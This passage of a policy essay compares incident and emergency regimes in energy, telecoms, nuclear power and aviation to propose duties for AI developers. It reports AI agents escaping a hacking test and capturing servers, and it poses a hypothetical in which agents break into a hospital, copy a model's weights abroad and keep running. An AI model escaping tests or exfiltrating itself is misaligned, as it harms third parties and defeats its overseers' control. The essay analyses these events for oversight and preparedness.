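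Consumers Energy had little financial reason to challenge an order that others would pay for. It joined the court case to protect its right to recover its costs from customers, and left the challenge to Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups. A law that compensates AI developers for obeying orders could also leave them little financial reason to challenge one, so it should let customers and state governments do so. The compensation should come from public funds, because a developer's other customers are no more responsible for the emergency than the developer is.

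In court, the government argued that the Energy Secretary does not have to wait for a blackout before issuing an emergency order. The government's lawyer said Congress had given the Secretary "sole discretion to determine how much risk is too much risk", according to S&P Global. Allowing early orders is sensible, since an order issued after a blackout cannot prevent it. But giving the Secretary sole discretion over the level of risk would leave judges with almost nothing to review.

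The challengers won on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that officials can act on a risk, but only if it is a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, calls for immediate action, and needs action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states". States normally decide which power plants open and close, so the judges treated section 202(c) as a last resort for when states, utilities and grid operators cannot or will not respond. The court said the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

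The Department of Energy still defends the orders. Its *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) says they have "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", and cites a federal report on the previous winter. Environmental groups respond that there is no evidence that the Campbell plant has ever prevented an outage.

The strongest figures are for the Florida unit, which generated 66,230 megawatt-hours between 31 January and 6 February 2026, during a severe winter storm, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). That is an average of about 390 megawatts, so the unit was clearly useful that week. But according to the same announcement, it was not due to shut down until June. Its output is good evidence for short orders during a storm, which the court accepts,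 and much weaker evidence for keeping a plant open all year.

After the ruling, the department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from a group of states led by West Virginia, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The department issued the seventh order while that request was pending. The court refused to rehear the case in December, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026). The Department of Energy could still take the case to the Supreme Court.

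The expiry date on the Campbell orders was a poor safeguard, because the court ruled on the first order more than a year after it had expired, and by then the department had issued several more. The FRONTIER Act would require a new finding each time a 90-day order is renewed. This may be a weak check, since for the seventh Campbell order the department only announced that the original emergency conditions "persist". An AI law should let officials renew an order once on their own authority and require court approval for any further renewal.

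Officials would probably read "emergency" even more broadly in an AI law. Engineers can compare expected electricity demand with the available plants, yet officials still disagreed about whether the Midwest had a shortage. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe nearly as well. Congress could write the court's test into the FRONTIER Act by requiring a risk that calls for immediate action by the Secretary in particular. The Secretary could not then suspend a model just because it might help someone build a weapon in a few years.

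### Orders to keep a model running

Suppose a developer decides to withdraw a model that emergency wards use to sort patients. Officials might reasonably want the developer to keep the model available to those wards for two days while the wards move to another system. None of the American AI bills described earlier clearly provides for this.

The power would have to be narrow. It should not apply when the developer has lost control of the model and is withdrawing it for that reason. It should also cover only existing customers and uses, because otherwise an official could use it to win a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

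### Outage reports and disaster reports

American telephone companies report outages to their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC created its present reporting system after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Under long-standing rules, a mobile company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a large outage. An outage generally counts as large if it lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 customers for half an hour. A fuller report is due within three days and a final one within 30 days.

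Companies can apply this test quickly because they only have to count customers and minutes, without knowing the cause. An AI law could similarly base its test on the number of outside computers that an agent has entered without permission. The threshold would have to be very low, perhaps a single computer, because an attack can spread to many others before anyone counts them.

The FCC set up a separate reporting system for major disasters in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina. It combines the companies' reports into anonymised figures that show emergency officials and the public where service is down. Most communications companies now have to use it. According to an FCC document, they report daily, starting the day after the system is activated, and file a final report within 24 hours of its deactivation. Companies that do this on time do not have to file ordinary outage reports for the same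 period.

AI developers would benefit from a similar arrangement. A developer fighting a serious attack could soon owe separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission. A short daily update that satisfied all of them would leave its engineers more time to deal with the attack, though the authorities would have to agree on the form of the update beforehand.

### How help between rivals became compulsory

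When a storm destroys one mobile company's masts, its customers can often still make calls on a rival's network, which is called roaming. American companies first promised this to one another voluntarily. After Hurricane Sandy knocked out about a quarter of the mobile sites in the affected area in 2012, the FCC proposed making each company publish how many of its sites still worked after a disaster. In 2016 several companies offered a cooperation agreement instead. The FCC endorsed it in place of regulation, as Converge Digest explains, but it bound only the companies that had joined.

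The agreement proved inadequate. After Hurricane Michael hit Florida in 2018, FCC investigators listed poor roaming arrangements among the reasons that service returned slowly. The FCC later cited Hurricane Ida, earthquakes in Puerto Rico, winter storms in Texas and wildfires as further evidence that networks were still vulnerable. In June 2022 it made the agreement's main promises compulsory for every mobile company that runs its own network, according to the Federal Register (2022). Companies had to comply by 1 May 2024.

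Each company must now have roaming and mutual aid agreements with its rivals. It must also help local governments prepare and keep the public informed about repairs. The FCC requires reports on how well the arrangements worked after a disaster. Companies had to finish a first round of roaming tests by the compliance date, according to the law firm site tlp.law. Advance testing is essential because engineers may lack the time or working phones to solve technical problems after a hurricane.

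The duties begin when federal officials activate their emergency communications plan or the daily disaster reports. A state that has started its own emergency response can also ask the FCC to activate the duties, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A company must try to restore its own network before it asks a competitor for roaming. The competitor can refuse if roaming is not technically feasible or would harm service to its own customers. These conditions stop a company from relying on its competitors' networks instead of maintaining its own.

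Electricity law encourages similar help. In an emergency that needs immediate action, a local utility outside federal regulation can connect its lines to a regulated company without becoming subject to that regulation. Without this exemption, the utility's lawyers might advise against connecting.

If officials suspend one AI developer's model, another developer could serve the affected hospitals for a few days. This would be harder than phone roaming, because phones follow common technical standards, while instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so hospitals would need to test the replacement in advance. Developers could also agree to lend security models and engineers to victims of an attack, help that Hugging Face needed in July.

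The history of roaming also shows a risk of relying on the White House accord on AI. A voluntary agreement can give regulators wording to build on, but it doesn't bind companies that stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon did. Mobile customers waited almost 12 years after Hurricane Sandy before carriers had to comply with roaming rules. Congress should require mutual aid between AI developers before a comparable series of disasters.

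### Wiretap capability and its security weakness

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone companies to make their networks capable of wiretaps before the police request one. The FBI had feared that digital switches and mobile phones would make court-ordered wiretaps impossible. Under the act, a company must be able to isolate one customer's calls and the numbers dialled, and deliver them to the police without alerting the customer. It must also protect the privacy of everyone else's calls. The police still need a court order or other legal authority for each wiretap. In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband and many internet calling services.

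CALEA specifies what companies must be able to do but does not let the police dictate the design of their equipment. A company that follows an accepted industry standard is treated as complying. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt older equipment, while companies generally had to pay for wiretap functions in equipment they installed after the start of 1995. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply. The same approach would suit a shutdown capability for AI models. The law could require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model within a set time, and let its engineers decide how.

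Security researchers have long objected that an intruder can use a built-in wiretap as easily as the police can. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone's switches to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the software that would normally manage and record such wiretaps, so its staff did not notice the taps for months. The Greek case is also an argument against the EU rule that lets the European Commission make AI companies switch off logs of what its evaluators do. Someone outside the evaluation team should keep a sealed record.

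In November 2024, American agencies announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telephone companies. The hackers had stolen call records and some private communications. They had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests, which could reveal whom the government was investigating. A system that gathers the government's wiretap requests in one place makes a break-in much more damaging, although CALEA probably did not cause these break-ins, since hackers can enter a telephone network through ordinary flaws in its equipment.

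In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November. A law that forces companies to build a dangerous capability should state clearly that they must also protect it.

A shutdown switch is less dangerous than a wiretap because someone who stole it could cut off every hospital that uses the model but could not read anyone's conversations. A permanent connection that let officials search a developer's logs or inspect its weights would be much closer to a wiretap, because an intruder could use it to steal both the logs and the weights. An AI law should therefore require developers to hand over logs quickly, without giving officials a permanent connection to their systems.

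CALEA requires an employee of the telephone company to take part in activating each wiretap on its premises, so the police cannot switch one on remotely. An AI developer's employee should likewise check that an emergency order is genuine before carrying it out, and a second employee should approve the shutdown of a whole model. An intruder may also be the model itself, as in the server takeover at OpenAI, so the controls that stop a model should run on machines its agents cannot reach.

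## Incident duties in nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear plants agree with their regulator in advance on which instrument readings count as an emergency. When one of these readings occurs, the operators must warn state and local officials within minutes, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Aviation law covers the period after an incident more fully. An independent agency takes charge of the evidence, and the manufacturer's engineers work under its direction.

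### From a plant reading to a warning

Every plant has an emergency plan approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The plan sorts emergencies into four classes and lists the readings that belong to each. The thresholds below are for loss of electric power, which is dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and most plants need electricity to cool it. They are typical of the industry's guidance, though each plant sets its own details.

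| What the control room's instruments show | Class | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No outside power for 15 minutes, with backup generators running | Unusual event | The plant alerts officials, and the public does nothing |
| Only one source of power left for 15 minutes | Alert | Staff go to the emergency centres as a precaution |
| No outside power and no generators for 15 minutes | Site area emergency | State and county teams prepare to protect the public |
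| No power, and little chance of restoring it within about four hours | General emergency | The plant recommends shelter or evacuation, and state or local officials decide |

Suppose outside power fails at 2:00 a.m. and the generators start. At 2:15 the operators declare an unusual event. They must notify the state and the surrounding counties by 2:30 and the NRC by 3:15. For readings that have no waiting period, an NRC manual gives staff 15 minutes to choose a class. The responses are also fixed beforehand. According to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, staff report to their posts at an alert in case conditions get worse, although the public is in no danger.

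Well-chosen thresholds reduce false alarms. In 2020, operators of the more than 90 American power reactors declared seven unusual events. An NRC review found that two of these probably would not have needed a declaration if their sites had adopted the latest industry guidance. AI developers have no comparable record to base thresholds on, so their first thresholds would probably produce more false alarms.

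### Reports on smaller events

Plants must also phone the NRC about events that are not emergencies. The regulation, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), sets the deadlines.

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | Operators depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public |
| Four hours | The safety rules force a shutdown, or the company plans a press release about a safety matter |
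| Eight hours | A safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a vital safety system from working |

The eight-hour rule covers near misses, but it excludes the failure of a single part if a working backup could have done the same job. The same exclusion would suit AI developers. A developer would report an agent that got past every barrier around a test, but not one that a second barrier stopped.

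The nuclear rule's exclusion for tests is also better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. A plant doesn't have to report that a safety system switched on during a test if this was "part of a pre-planned sequence". OpenAI had planned a hacking test, but nobody had planned for the agents to leave it, so the same wording would not have excused the company from reporting in July.

The plant must also report past events that it discovers within three years of their occurrence. While an event continues, the plant must report at once if conditions worsen, say whether its countermeasures are working, and pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Few AI laws require this last kind of information, and in July it might have been the most useful information OpenAI could have shared. The NRC can also ask the plant to keep a phone line open throughout the event.

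In an emergency classed as an alert or higher, a nuclear plant must switch on a data link that sends readings to the NRC within an hour. The plant activates the link itself, and only for emergencies and drills. An AI developer could share an agent's network activity in the same way, without giving officials a permanent connection that an intruder could exploit.

### What Three Mile Island changed

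Many of these rules date from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

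The plant declared an emergency almost three hours after the accident began. Its call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, because the office had not yet opened. Two days later, NRC officials in Washington heard of a high radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. They did not know that a helicopter had taken the reading directly above the plant's vent. The governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

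An earlier warning could have prevented the accident. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

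Within a year of the accident, a new rule required plants to phone the NRC's operations centre within one hour of any event on a list of significant events (NRC (1980)). Later in 1980 the NRC required emergency plans for a zone of about ten miles around each plant, along with the 15-minute warning to state and local officials. It also extended its resident inspector programme, which began at some plants in 1978, to every site.

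### Inspectors and exercises

Resident inspectors work at the plant full time, normally at least two per site. The company must give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. This seems a simpler way to keep a company from preparing for an inspection than the EU's power to switch off a developer's logs. An inspector who already knows the engineers could also save hours during an incident.

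Being on site does not guarantee that inspectors notice a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had worked there for years without recognising the signs. The NRC limits how long inspectors stay at one plant, usually to seven years, to stop them from growing too close to the company.

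At least every two years, each US nuclear plant holds a full exercise with state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the state and local officials. The scenarios have to vary. Some include an attack on the plant, and others end without a significant release of radiation, so that participants can't assume they will have to order an evacuation. AI exercises should likewise include false alarms.

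### Pressure to report less

The nuclear industry thinks some of this reporting is wasteful. In 2000 the NRC cut reports on events of little safety significance. In 2018 the industry's trade association asked it to abolish the fast reports on nonemergency events, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). The NRC later planned to drop those that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other information.

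The NRC is also rewriting its rules more broadly. In September 2026 it proposed new requirements for nonemergency reports (Hale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In July it had proposed letting every reactor scale its emergency planning to its risks and allowing more flexibility in the exercises held before a plant starts up (POWER 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, the agency is also considering whether to change the 15-minute warning, because a hasty evacuation can hurt more people than the radiation would. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questions whether the agency has studied the combined effect of all its changes on safety.

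Dropping duplicate reports is reasonable, since plants also send a written account of significant events within 60 days. But plants should still have to report a disabled safety system within eight hours, because another plant may have the same fault at the same time.

### Notification and evidence in aviation

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, its operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. The duty covers any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. It also covers listed incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must file a written report on an accident within ten days.

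The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and all related records until the NTSB takes or releases them. It may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage to the wreckage, and must first record the wreckage's original position, if possible with photographs. The AI equivalent would be to copy a server's memory and storage before rebuilding the server. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server that its agents captured on 5 July, but no such rule required it to.

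A duty to preserve recordings does not help if the equipment has already erased them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours. AI logs could be lost in the same way, which supports the minimum retention period suggested earlier.

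### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot keep experts on every aircraft and engine. It therefore invites companies and unions to join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their specialists. A party must have some connection to the accident and useful technical knowledge. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The specialists help collect and check facts under an NTSB investigator, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties can submit their own proposed conclusions.

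*Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, warned that parties facing huge lawsuits have conflicting interests. A manufacturer's engineers may know which questions would embarrass their employer and avoid raising them. RAND recommended that the board draw more on independent experts. Victims' families, who can't be parties, also object that the company they are suing sees the evidence long before they do.

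Defenders of the system reply that nobody understands the aircraft as well as its manufacturer, which may need to fix others the same day. Parties with opposing interests also check one another. After a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that a pilot's actions could explain the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jam had most likely made the rudder move the wrong way. It did not adopt Boeing's explanation, but the investigation took more than four years.

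The NTSB can also punish a party to an investigation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after a Boeing executive discussed unreleased details with reporters. The threat of losing access works because companies want to stay involved.

OpenAI chose its own investigators last summer, which is the reverse of the party system. Under that system, an official investigator would have set the scope of the investigation, and Hugging Face's engineers could have challenged OpenAI's account. An investigator of AI incidents would still need more independent expertise than the NTSB has, because often only one company understands a frontier model, and AI has no equivalent of a pilots' union to contradict that company.

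### Findings that cannot become evidence

Federal law forbids anyone to use the NTSB's report on an accident, including its conclusion about the cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Factual reports by its investigators can still be used. The rule is meant to keep the board from becoming an expert witness for one side, and parties may be more candid when its conclusions can't decide a lawsuit. Critics say that this deprives families of the best available analysis, and many have to pay experts to repeat it. The compromise is fair if the families can get the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents should therefore still let victims use the developer's logs in court.

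The board can't order anyone to act on its findings either. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded unacceptably to 11 of the board's 33 recommendations, in the board's view. One of the 11 was to require a system that, according to the board's chair, could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. An investigator without regulatory power can criticise the regulator freely but can't impose the remedy itself.

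### Protection for people who report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now takes reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database, and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

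If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days and meet certain other conditions. These include that the violation was unintentional and that the person had not been found in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It is much narrower than immunity and applies to individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect the company.

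The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. There is more direct evidence from Denmark that protection increases reporting. After a 2001 law gave Danish air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, they filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. A new reporting system and publicity probably contributed. The increase is still too large to dismiss, though it doesn't measure how much safer flying became.

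Someone also has to act on the reports. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times since 2021, including 85 times when they were extremely close. The FAA had the data but had not closed the helicopter route. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an NTSB official was still stressing the need to share safety data.

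An AI scheme on this model would let an engineer report that an agent had escaped a test, or that managers had dismissed a warning, without first persuading the company's lawyers. The engineer's identity would be harder to hide than in aviation, because only a few people may know about an experiment. Liability relief for companies, such as the 12-month proposal in Washington or a European safe harbour, would not protect the engineer from being fired.

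### Proposals for an AI investigator

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2016 for independent investigations of serious failures by algorithms. He later proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Ortega's incident regime, described earlier, also draws on American rules for nuclear power and aviation. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's CSET studied transport, health care and cybersecurity for *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), which proposes combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

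The United States has tried a similar board for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, with members from government and industry. In 2024 it published a report that severely criticized Microsoft for failing to stop hackers linked to China from reading American officials' email. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those it might investigate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's outside members while the board was investigating the Chinese break-ins at telephone companies.

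An AI board should therefore have its own statute, full-time members and the power to demand records and testimony. The NTSB has all three, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the government as well as companies. Even these arrangements give its independence limited protection, since President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025.

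The board would also need to work faster than the NTSB, because a developer might replace the model several times in the one to two years that an NTSB investigation usually takes. The NTSB normally publishes initial facts within about 30 days and can issue urgent recommendations at any point, and an AI board should do both.

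## The regimes compared, and whether older duties suit AI developers

A nuclear plant in the United States must warn officials of an emergency within minutes, while an AI developer in California can have 15 days. Because these rules cover very different events, the easiest way to compare them and the others described so far is to apply each to the same hypothetical incident.

### One incident under each regime

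A frontier developer is testing how well an unreleased model can break into computers. The model exceeds the computing threshold in the American state laws, and the company is large enough to fall under every law and bill compared here. The test doesn't involve any of the company's released models.

- At hour 0, an engineer finds that agents have left the test and taken over an administrator's account at a hospital group. Nobody is hurt.
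- At hour 2, the company stops the test.
- At hour 8, its staff find that an agent sent a very large file to rented servers abroad. The file may contain the model's weights.
- At hour 10, the company warns the hospital group. Neither California's law nor the AI Kill Switch Act would require this warning.
- At hour 30, the group's ambulance dispatch system fails. Something is still changing its database, so a copy of the model may be running on the rented servers.
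- At hour 33, a patient suffers lasting injury because an ambulance comes too late. The company hears about it at once.

The comparison assumes that the developer and the hospitals are in each jurisdiction in turn, and that the New York and Illinois laws are fully in force.

No AI law now in force clearly requires the developer to report anything to an authority before the dispatch system fails. In California, a loss of control is not reportable until it injures someone, so the duty begins at hour 33. Because other patients are still in danger, the developer then has until hour 57 to warn the police or a public safety agency. It has 15 days to report to Cal OES. At hour 30, when lives are plainly at risk, the developer could still argue that it owes no report. The clause on models that deceive their developers might apply earlier, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk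 of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois define incidents in much the same way and require the full report within 105 hours. New York also requires large developers to name a contact in advance for government inquiries and lets the Department of Financial Services write further rules as needed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden describes a similar contact requirement in Illinois. These contacts might not answer the phone at night, but New York could probably require them to by regulation.

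In the EU, the result depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI's July breach also involved a released model, but this incident does not, so the developer would have a good argument that it need not report anything. If the act does apply, the company would have until hour 120 under the Code of Practice to report the cyber breach to the AI Office. The hospital group would have to give a separate warning by about hour 34 under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law.

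Chinese police could demand the logs and an engineer's help from hour 0 if they knew about the break-in. The developer might not have to report the incident, because the rules seem to put that duty on the organisation whose network was harmed. The hospital group would have to report by about hour 31 if its dispatch system counts as critical infrastructure. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

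In Australia, the hospital group would have to call the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) by hour 42, and the developer would have no duties. A minister could authorise demands and orders only if there were a risk of serious national harm, and one failed dispatch system might not meet that test.

Two of the bills in Congress would require reports somewhat sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the developer would have to warn a law enforcement agency by hour 54 and report to the Commerce Department by hour 72. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, or less if Commerce set a shorter limit for continuing harm. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, but it might not apply. It excludes structured testing, and the House version defines a covered company by the technology it makes available to others, so the developer could argue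 that the bill does not cover an unreleased model.

The Institute for Law & AI's amendments would make the break-in reportable in California at hour 0. The full report would still not be due for 15 days, but the 24-hour warning period would start when the dispatch system failed instead of when a patient was hurt.

Ortega proposes a 24-hour limit, which would give officials notice six hours before the ambulances were affected. However, a company would write its safety argument, which defines what counts as an incident, only before public release, so an unreleased model might not have one. Companies should also have to write one before dangerous tests.

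If nuclear rules were applied by analogy, the developer would have to give a warning almost immediately. Airlines must also report certain incidents at once, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt, and an agent's escape from its test is reasonably comparable to such a fire. The telephone rules would add little because they are based on the loss of a company's own service, and the developer's customers have not lost any.

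| Regime | First report from the developer | Can officials demand logs? | Can they examine the model? | Can they order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Hour 57 to police or a safety agency, then 15 days after the injury to Cal OES | Only under general powers | No special power | No |
| New York and Illinois | Hour 57 to police or a safety agency, then hour 105 to state offices | Only under general powers | No special power | No |
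| EU AI Act | Hour 120 to the AI Office, if the act covers the model | Yes, if covered | Yes, if covered | Possibly, if covered |
| China | None clearly due | Yes, at once | Probably | Probably |
| Australia | None | Yes, if a minister approves | Only by stepping in | Yes, if a minister approves and the company will not or cannot act |
| Existing US federal powers | None | Yes, by subpoena or under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Indirectly, through export controls or a court |
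| PROPOSAL: FRONTIER Act | Hour 54 to law enforcement, then hour 72 to Commerce | No general power | Through a new outside assessment | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| PROPOSAL: AI Kill Switch Act | Day 15 to Homeland Security, if the bill applies | Yes | Yes, after an order | Yes, if the bill applies |
| PROPOSALS: California | Hour 54 to police or a safety agency, then day 15 to Cal OES | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the plan the governor published |
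| Nuclear rules, by analogy | Within minutes to state and local officials, then the regulator | Yes | Yes, through resident inspectors | Yes |
| Aviation rules, by analogy | At once to the accident investigator | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only by the regulator |

Nearly all these powers are weakest against the copy abroad. The developer had stopped the model on its own machines by hour 2, so a shutdown order would add little. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States, but only "consistent with applicable law", and the foreign cloud company could insist on a request from its own government. Officials might not find the servers by themselves, since according to The Future Society, no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

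An information demand is therefore more useful than an emergency order for dealing with the copy. The developer can supply the server addresses, the file size and the patterns of behaviour by which others might recognise the model. It can also warn the hospital not to reconnect its systems too soon. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat, because a contained system may have left dormant copies that restart when officials relax the restrictions.

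### Whether the usual reasons for these duties hold

Governments impose emergency duties on power companies and airlines mainly because these companies have facts nobody else has, only they can act in time, their failures hurt other people, and their competitors may have the same fault. These reasons do not all apply equally to AI developers.

A developer that hosts its own model often has more exclusive knowledge than a power company, because a grid operator can see a power station go offline, while outsiders cannot see an agent's instructions or what else it has tried. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises by the research organisation RAND in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model,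 FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The officials could not assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Exercises like these follow a script, so they are better evidence of what officials lack than of which remedy would work.

The developer does not have all the facts, however. The hospital has the records of the damage, and the foreign cloud company has the servers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four American exercises in which rogue AI agents attacked robots, vehicles and infrastructure. Participants expected to need information from the owners of the affected networks as well as help from AI companies. Because each holds information the others lack, there is good reason to make developers report and to put duties on victims and cloud companies too.

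The developer is also the only one able to act in time, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. Nobody else could have ended the test at hour 2. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the cloud company is better able to act, so the order should go to whoever controls the computers.

Even the developer's staff may be too slow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents. If an AI system deliberately resists control, he recommends a planned escalation, up to shutting down power supplies and factories. The distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply at hour 0, when nobody knows why the agents left the test. A cut-off that stops a test as soon as an agent reaches an outside network would work in both cases, and is cheap enough to require.

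Harm to outsiders is at least as strong a reason to impose a duty on AI developers as on the older industries. An airline has its own reasons to prevent a crash, since it would lose an aircraft, its crew and its passengers' trust. The developer may have less to lose from harm to the hospital group, which may never have been its customer, because its commercial products still work perfectly. Lawsuits might make the developer pay, but they take years. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies invest too little in preparing for failures because they bear the costs while the benefits are spread across society. This is a good argument for a legal duty, since a company that prepares voluntarily pays for something its competitors can skip.

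Two reactors with the same valve plainly have the same weakness, but it is less obvious that competing AI developers share a flaw, because they train their models separately. They do use similar methods and tests, however, and Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models after OpenAI announced the July breach. This is decent evidence of a shared problem, although it comes from only two companies. It supports confidential warnings to other developers more than immediate publication, from which attackers could learn the method.

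### No licence and no monopoly

A local power company usually has a protected territory and can recover approved costs from its customers. Airlines and nuclear plants need licences, which a regulator can restrict or withdraw. AI developers generally get no monopoly and need no licence, so they can fairly object that society is asking them for a public service without offering anything in return.

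Danger to others is enough to justify a duty even without such a bargain. Carmakers have no monopoly either, and in the United States they must tell the government about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. The lack of a licence matters more for enforcement, because a regulator cannot threaten to withdraw permission to operate. An AI law therefore needs its own fines and a clear procedure for inspections.

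It also affects who should pay. A developer cannot pass its costs on to captive customers, and a foreign competitor may avoid them altogether. Keeping an engineer on call is a trivial expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a suspension lasting several months could ruin it. That is a reason to compensate the company if the order proves mistaken.

### No agreed measure of danger

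Nuclear plant staff can tell from their instruments whether the power has failed, but AI developers have no comparable reading for loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that definitions of loss of control differ and that those from other safety-critical industries fit AI poorly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These can help researchers decide what to look for, but an engineer on duty cannot quickly establish that a model is scheming.

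*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the European exercises, officials without an agreed threshold spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding, which suggests that this gap could delay the response to a real incident.

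Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when participants did not know how much was needed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. The comparison with AI companies is loose, but it suggests that a rough threshold agreed now would be more useful than a precise one agreed after several disasters.

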